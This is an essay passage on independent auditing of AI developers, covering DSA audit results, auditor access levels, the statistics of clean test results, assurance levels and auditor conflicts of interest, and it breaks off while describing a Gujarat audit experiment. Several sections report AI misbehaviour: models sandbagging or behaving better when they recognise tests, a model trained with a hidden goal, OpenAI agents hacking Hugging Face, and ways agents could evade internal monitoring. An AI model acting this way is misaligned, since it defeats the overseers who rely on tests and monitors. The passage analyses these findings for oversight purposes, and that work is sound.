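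A company can't rewrite its legal duties, and some of them are easy to audit. Under the new Illinois law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, so an auditor can compare when the developer learned this with when it reported. Other duties are so open to interpretation that a pass only reflects the auditor's reading of the law, which a regulator or court may later reject. A law can also make the company's own promises part of the standard. According to the law firm Cooley, the Illinois statute requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety framework, and the auditor judges whether they have substantially complied with the statute. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI.

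### Auditing a company against its own promises

A company that writes its own standard can pass any audit against it by promising very little. A more careful company makes more promises that it could fail to keep, so its audit may look worse.

Such audits still have some value, because an auditor with access to a company's records can find broken promises that outsiders would miss. Anthropic's late evaluations, for example, counted as a lapse only because Anthropic had set itself a deadline.

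Audits can also lead companies to define vague commitments. Auditors cannot test a commitment to act "promptly" without asking what the company means by it, and once the answer appears in a published report, outsiders can criticize it. This has happened with audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews platforms' own definitions that appear in the published reports. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as within 72 hours. It considered users to be posting clearly illegal content "frequently" once they had seven violations in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours in the country or region concerned. Holznagel called the second definition, which had been secret until the report was published, surprisingly friendly to offenders.

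A company that expects an audit may also weaken its promises, by deleting one it might break or replacing a specific number with a vague description. A law can limit this by prescribing what the promises must cover. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they can still set the thresholds high.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves, and to compare a developer's practices with the law and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. An auditor could then report that a developer had kept a promise and that the promise was too weak. This seems clearly better than checking promises alone, but competent reviewers will disagree more often, as they could over METR's review of Anthropic. Best practice in this industry is also mostly whatever a handful of developers do, so the comparison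 will expose a developer that lags behind the others more easily than a weakness they all share.

### Narrowing the scope: HireVue

An auditee can limit what the auditor examines, even when the criteria are good. HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. In 2019 a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the product, including its analysis of applicants' faces. In 2020 HireVue hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of such algorithms. ORCAA examined one use of the software, the ready-made assessments that employers gave to early-career candidates.

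HireVue announced the result in January 2021, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and said it had stopped using facial analysis. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the audit report, objected that the report did not support such a broad message. ORCAA had not examined the parts that had drawn the most criticism, which were the facial analysis and the assessments that predicted applicants' job performance.

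ORCAA's conclusion may well have been right for the assessments it studied, and no auditor can examine everything. But many readers would have taken a sentence about one use as a verdict on the company's software in general. Desai warns that customers could make the same mistake about frontier developers if major risks fall outside an evaluator's scope.

A list of what a full audit would cover makes such gaps easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A SOC 2 report mostly concerns theft and tampering. An audit of a hiring tool's fairness falls under unintended behaviour, and ORCAA covered only part of that. The people who design audit policies can also choose the scope badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment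 Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### The Digital Services Act audits

The DSA is the largest mandatory test of auditing against open-ended duties. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Many of the duties are specific, such as naming a contact point for the authorities. But Article 34 requires companies to assess "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, and Article 35 requires companies to mitigate them. The auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance.

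The DSA covers the algorithms that choose what users see, although it is not an AI law, and it now also applies to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, will therefore need risk assessments and independent audits.

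Companies published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, had done 17 of them, by the count of Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The social network X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counted the auditors' conclusions on each service's duties. These are six of the 19:

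| Service | Auditor | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| AliExpress | KPMG | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

The numbers depend as much on the auditors as on the services. Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on 30 of Booking.com's 80 duties, though it seems unlikely that a hotel site posed more of a problem than Facebook. Auditors also use different categories. FTI never used "partly compliant" for X, while EY's later report on Google Play, published by Google (2025), classes partial compliance as a kind of negative conclusion. Zornetta adds that comparing platforms is virtually impossible because the audits covered different periods.

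In the second round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. Under the EU's rules, a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so it hardly separates good platforms from bad ones. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 6% of these were negative, down from 11% a year earlier, and 79% were positive, up from 72%. KPMG is itself one of the auditors, and these percentages exclude duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion.

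Wikipedia went from a perfect record to the highest share of negative conclusions. Part of this change may come from how the conclusions were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article.

### How auditors coped without a benchmark

KPMG's breakdown of the second round shows how differently auditors treated specific and open-ended duties:

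| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Promptly tell people the decision on content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the documents behind the assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Mitigate systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

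Auditors were willing to fail platforms for late or missing notices, but on systemic risk, where nobody had defined what made an assessment good enough, they mostly passed platforms and added comments. KPMG attributes the comments to the broad, subjective wording of the law. According to Albert, X was the only company to receive a negative conclusion on the systemic risk duties in the first round of audits, and the auditors' recommendations were generally vague requests for clearer policies or better documents.

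The auditors avoided setting benchmarks. For Facebook, Holznagel found, EY copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta, Facebook's owner, had one. EY's contract with Meta barred it from interpreting the law. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), from the second-round audit of X, follows the same approach and lists "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks" among X's responsibilities. Accountants have some reason to be careful, since only a court can settle what a law means, and under the EU's detailed audit rules they are supposed to draw on the platform's own benchmarks. But an auditor who accepts the platform's reading of a duty ends up checking the company against its own promises, even though the Act was meant to supply an outside standard.

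Auditors also checked procedures instead of results. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds that Google had used to rate each risk, but apparently did not estimate any of the risks itself. Platforms must do an extra assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Albert notes that KPMG, Deloitte and EY each told a client to write a clearer policy on when to do this. None of them said that a particular feature should have had an extra assessment, because that would have required deciding what "critical" means.

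The auditors promised even less about algorithms. EY's report on YouTube offers no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of its algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. KPMG later reported that negative conclusions on recommender systems had disappeared in the second round of audits. But those conclusions concerned duties on disclosure and user choice, so the improvement is weak evidence about what the algorithms promote.

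Even on user choice, a clean audit result could be misleading. Facebook has to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that users had to keep reselecting this feed. EY's first audit did not mention the problem. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court sided with the campaigners in a preliminary ruling.

Most auditors declined to reach a conclusion where the Commission was already investigating a platform. EY did this for 14 of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes the big firms had recommended the practice. Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel argues persuasively that nothing in the Act permits it. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion usually lacks evidence that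 the client should have supplied, but EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The practice also leaves the duties that most need independent review without an auditor's judgement.

FTI, by contrast, gave negative conclusions on both X's assessment and its mitigation of systemic risks, even though X was under investigation. X left borderline posts up but limited how many people saw them. It counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have considered it as a possible source of risk. X also claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. Auditors don't need a precise benchmark to identify faults this basic, which suggests that they can apply an open-ended duty at least to the worst failures.

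However, a stricter auditor is not always more accurate. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already preliminarily found the opposite. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide that access.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the second round. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties that were under investigation and found no violation among the rest. It wrote that without the gaps its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments", but because of them it gave a negative opinion. EY had the same kind of gap in its audit of Facebook and issued no overall opinion. The two platforms were in much the same position but received different results because their auditors handled missing conclusions differently.

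### New benchmarks since 2025

The EU has begun to specify what some of the open-ended duties require. Since July 2025, a code of conduct on disinformation has served as a benchmark for the duty to mitigate risks, and auditors check each year whether signatories comply with it (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, 2026). Some of the circularity remains because companies helped draft the code and signing it is voluntary.

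The Commission itself wrote the guidelines on protecting minors that it issued in the same month. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. The third round is still incomplete, and Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not show whether users are safe.

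In one early case, an auditor rejected a platform's reading of an open-ended duty. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adult users' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had given the same rating the year before, so the guidelines may not explain the decision, but they do give the auditor an official text to cite against the platform's interpretation.

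## What access auditors get and what their tests can show

Even with a clear standard, an auditor needs evidence, and the AI developer holds nearly all of it. US developers mostly decide for themselves what to share until 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement takes effect and brings rights of access, and for years they shared little. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found that the known voluntary audits of leading models had relied mainly on sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. They argued that auditors with deeper access could find problems that such audits miss.

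### Degrees of access

Casper and colleagues borrow most of their terms for auditors' access from software testing. An auditor with "black-box" access can only query the model, much as a customer does. "Grey-box" access also lets the auditor see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. "White-box" access covers the whole model, including its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Later proposals add interviews with staff.

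| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run sets of test questions, try to trick the model | Failures on the inputs tried | Rare failures, suppressed abilities |
| Partial internals | Use word probabilities to guide attacks | Harmful answers that the model nearly gave | Depends on what the developer shares |
| Full weights | Calculate attacks, retrain the model, study its internal signals | Weak points and abilities that queries miss | How the developer trained and tested it |
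| Documents, data and staff | Check methods, records and decisions | Skipped tests, bad data, careless reasoning | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor limited to queries has to guess which ones matter. This works badly for finding backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. The auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot does not explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief could run it without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

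An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and a program can use these calculations to search for an input that makes the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it briefly on new examples) to test whether it still has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. Access to word probabilities gives some of the same advantage. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful answer, an auditor who can only send queries would need about 1,000 attempts to see it happen once, but an auditor who can see the probabilities would notice the risk immediately.

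Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models and so had an interest in deeper access. But an experiment by a developer also suggests that deeper access helps auditors. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. The experiment covered only one planted flaw and four teams. It also doesn't show how much the weights helped by themselves, because the successful teams could search the training data too.

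*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum for any audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the specific system and show how it would behave in practice. Queries also work on any kind of model and carry less risk of a leak. The paper's position is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour in general by reading its weights, so an auditor who had the weights but never ran the model would learn very little.

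Auditors with access to a company's documents and staff can find problems that querying its model would not uncover. METR examined Anthropic's evidence and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Full access to one model can also mislead auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, tests of a public product do not reveal riskier internal models or poor protection against theft. The audited version might also have had a stricter filter than the one customers use. Two components that are each safe might be dangerous when connected, for instance when a program chains together many harmless-looking requests.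 Auditors can avoid these errors only if they know what other models and systems exist, and they usually have to ask the company to find out.

### How developers protect their secrets

The reasons for keeping some information from the public also apply to auditors, who could leak it or be hacked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive information.

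Casper and colleagues describe a technical option they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and the auditor can run any calculation on them through an interface but cannot copy them. They say this permits every white-box technique they list. However, someone has to build the interface, and the developer could see what the auditor runs unless the design prevents it. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that also stop the developer from observing the tests, because otherwise the developer could train its models to pass them.

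Developers can also protect secrets physically, by having auditors work in the company's offices and on its laptops. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with a "clean team", a few people who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that information would give them a conflict of interest. Contracts add a legal penalty for leaks.

A more ambitious approach would let the auditor and the developer run a test without showing each other their secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using sealed-off areas of a chip called "secure enclaves". According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials have covered only small systems that no customer uses.

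These protections mean that readers may never see the evidence behind a conclusion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. These are reasonable ways to guard trade secrets, but the ban on publishing results about internal models seems hard to justify in full, because some of the most serious risks may come from those models and a general conclusion about them need not reveal how they work.

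### What a clean set of results proves

Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 randomly chosen requests to a chatbot, and it handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

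The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures daily. The true number could also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish the two. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million trials without a failure, the same number as in three days of real use. A single failure among the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

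The calculation also assumes that the grader, often another AI model, recognises every failure. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

A bigger problem is that test cases are almost never a random sample of real use. Testers write them or take them from existing collections, while customers hold long conversations in dozens of languages, upload files and connect the model to other software. Suppose all 3,000 tests are short chats, but in a fifth of real use the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer. The tests then provide no upper bound on the model's failure rate in that fifth.

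Test cases also tend to resemble each other. If a tester generates 3,000 questions by making 100 small variations on each of 30 templates, the model may well handle all the variations on a template the same way. In the worst case, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

Finally, an average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from attackers, because they choose their inputs. A model that fails on one request in a million is safe enough for a customer who would only hit that request by chance, but an attacker can search for one that triggers the failure and share it.

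Testers have good reasons not to sample at random. A clean result on 3,000 dangerous requests may be more reassuring than one on 3,000 ordinary requests, most of which would be about recipes and homework. But the auditor can't convert that result into a failure rate for the whole product. That would take a sample of real conversations, which raises privacy problems and which the developer is better placed to collect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. An outside auditor could check the monitoring and draw its own sample from the records.

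### When testers fail to find a dangerous ability

When an auditor tries and fails to bring out a dangerous ability in a model, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the auditor may not have had the skill, time or tools to succeed. The same limit applies to failed attacks in red-teaming.

The UK's AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The safeguards had improved, but a team that stopped after six hours would have reported that it found no way through the newer model's safeguards, and readers could easily have taken this to mean that none existed.

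A low score can also come from a test that measures the wrong thing. Hacking competitions, for example, may measure skill at puzzles better than skill at real attacks, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading US developers. A biology test may similarly measure textbook knowledge when the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work.

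Models may also underperform on purpose, which is called "sandbagging". In an experiment published in December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at the AI Security Institute, had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify them, which it could not do reliably. Querying the models didn't work because the sandbagging ones imitated weaker models convincingly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but such training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do at its best can still use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. But getting that score requires permission to train the model, which most auditors do not have.

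A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Today's models are much more capable and may well do better. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

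The rule of three shows how much this could weaken a clean result. Suppose a model would fail at rate *p* in real use, but recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate during testing is then (1 − *r*) × *p*. After 3,000 clean trials, the auditor knows that this rate is below 0.1%, so *p* could be as high as 0.1% / (1 − *r*). If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the limit rises to 1%, or 100,000 failures a day in the earlier example. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no limit on *p*. Nobody knows *r* precisely for a current model, and this adjustment applies only to failures that the model can avoid by being careful. A model that does not know a drug's correct dose will also get it wrong in a test.

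Auditors can make negative results more informative by testing more thoroughly and reporting how much effort they made. They can test versions of the model without safeguards, fine-tune the model, and compare their time and budget with a plausible attacker's. They can also look for dangerous behaviour in settings that don't resemble tests, such as the developer's daily work with the model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside companies because testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late. A developer may use a model internally long before the public gets it, and the risk then depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.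 The behaviour arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually see a model. Apollo offers embedded evaluations and benefits if developers agree to them, but testing the finished model could not have prevented what an earlier version had already done.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can know how much of this uncertainty remains. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

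| Level | Scope and time | Main access | What the auditor still cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, word probabilities, some internal documents, key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2 | One or more systems and company practices; months | Partial internals, training and test logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
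| AAL-3 | The whole company; several years | All weights and training data, live monitoring, any relevant employee | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | The whole company; continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion has all the weaknesses of a negative result. The authors accept that some other fields would not call such work an audit, but consider it meaningfully better than a company's assessment of itself.

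AAL-2 seems the most important step up, because the auditor begins to check the company's statements against direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests, removes the safeguards to see what the model does without them, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. Interviews help show whether staff follow the written procedures. An audit like this should catch carelessness and the selective reporting of favourable results, but it still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

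An AAL-3 auditor could examine anything and would see major decisions as the company makes them. Records of computing power would help the auditor detect large training runs the company had not disclosed. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, several independent teams would inspect the company and its hardware, and the company would reward employees who report hidden computing power. The authors think governments might eventually need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

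They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and want the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They said AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, also depending on investment, but were uncertain about both dates. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest of these figures is small for a company that spends billions on computing power. Developers' reluctance to share secrets and a shortage of qualified people are probably greater obstacles than cost.

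The scale is useful mainly because it discourages readers from treating every audit as equal. But it combines time, access and scope, which do not always go together. An auditor might spend only three weeks at a company but get access to its source code, or spend six months there and see only documents. A single number would not show this difference, so a report should state all three as well as the level.

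Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. In a voluntary AI audit, this would be difficult for an auditor that wants the company to invite it back.

### What assessors get in practice

The Frontier Model Forum's report gives the developers' own account of why they bring in outside assessors, and it lists three purposes. Assessors may confirm a company's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They may test the model with their own methods. Or they may supply expertise and staff that the company lacks, for example in biology. Only the first two check a company's claims, because an expert who designs a biology test for a developer is doing the developer's work, even if the expert is independent.

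The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its report that tests are often hard to repeat properly, because an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records, including the exact wording of the questions. Models also give varying answers to the same question. The Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. But the report describes its members' practices without setting requirements, and it leaves developers to decide when to involve assessors and how deeply.

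Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only query access, and many had no more access than any customer. Government institutes sometimes got more. Anthropic, for instance, has given the AI Security Institute internal documents and versions of its models with and without safeguards. Some institutes have also seen models' "chains of thought", the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes can show that a model suspected it was being tested or considered cheating, but they don't always accurately record why it acted as it did.

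The Hugging Face incident led both OpenAI and Anthropic to promise outside evaluators, in September 2026, access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff, but acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what they should see. The table compares two assessments done without such access with three arrangements announced since the promises. The two assessments are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned the Hugging Face hack, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was a document review. Details of the three arrangements come from Transluce, Apollo Research's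 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| Assessor | Developer | People and time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on the hack | OpenAI | Three people, six days | Work on site with data about the agents' behaviour |
| METR, on the August 2026 Risk Report | Anthropic | Three authors | The company's internal report only |
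| METR, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Six people | Office space, company equipment, internal tools |
| Apollo Research, from November 2026 | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Transluce, from December 2026 | OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, their chains of thought, selected tests and past records |

METR had six days, which is very little time to reconstruct a multi-day hack by many agents. It had planned to spend only two days, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the data METR first received were too limited. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's August report was even lighter. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound, but not whether the facts in it were true. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions.

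The newer arrangements are better, but OpenAI's fall short of what it promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx complaining that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

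Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms break the promise. He says the fourth assessor, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, seems to be doing something close to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

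How much these limits matter depends on the assessment's purpose. Apollo is examining four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control. Training records and the models themselves are probably more useful for checking these claims than Slack messages. But an assessor looking for problems that nobody has thought to mention needs informal conversations, and staff may be reluctant to raise doubts if the company must join the discussion. None of these arrangements is clearly a full AAL-2 audit. Apollo's team has enough time for one, but it is examining how models might subvert control, and an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's wider practices.

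### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, in which two researchers used deep access to stress-test OpenAI's automated system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The system watches for signs that the agents are acting against their developers' intentions. One researcher came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

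The two researchers set out mainly to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitoring system covered, and to assess whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and the monitoring system's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the system's coverage and several ways an agent could have avoided it. They gave OpenAI their full findings in a 61-page internal report.

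The researchers could not have done this work with query access alone, because querying OpenAI's models does not reveal how the company monitors its own agents. Documents alone might have shown only how the designers intended the system to work. The exercise was still narrow, covering the system as it stood on 21 July and excluding improvements that OpenAI was already making. It showed that agents could have escaped monitoring but did not show that any had.

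OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). METR said it had not evaluated those claims. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system in which automated checks of a model's internal signals and reviews by other AI models come before a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The company appears to have taken the findings seriously, but so far the public has only its word that the repairs work. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring, which could test the repairs.

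## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI invited METR to test its monitoring and will decide whether to invite METR back. Most auditees likewise pick their auditor, usually pay the fee and can choose someone else next time, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

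### How the conflict affects an audit

A company can look for a lenient auditor, which distorts results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are borderline, and any competent auditor has a 30% chance of judging them adequate. If the developer sounds out three auditors who judge independently, then hires one who would pass the safeguards, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%.

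An auditor who wants more clients also has a reason to become known as lenient. X replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO after FTI had faulted X's handling of systemic risk. X may have had other reasons, but any firm hoping to audit a platform could conclude that criticizing a client might lose it the contract.

A company can also limit what the auditor examines, as happened with ORCAA's report on HireVue. Desai warns that a developer may push to narrow the scope after an assessor finds a serious flaw.

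The hope of future business may soften a report too. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Consulting for the audited company adds to the pressure, as it may have done at Enron. An auditor who helped design a safeguard would also later judge its own work. Individual auditors may also be thinking about their next job. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that the companies to be audited often make lucrative offers to the few people with the right skills.

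AI auditors may worry more about losing access than about losing fees. METR says it has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access. A financial auditor who loses a client can approach thousands of other listed companies, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI's models, has already done several joint studies with the company. Those studies gave Apollo useful experience, but also a relationship with OpenAI that it could lose.

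### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

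Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and taking and analysing the samples properly at a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different scheme in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit such audits. They put 233 of these into the new scheme at random and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

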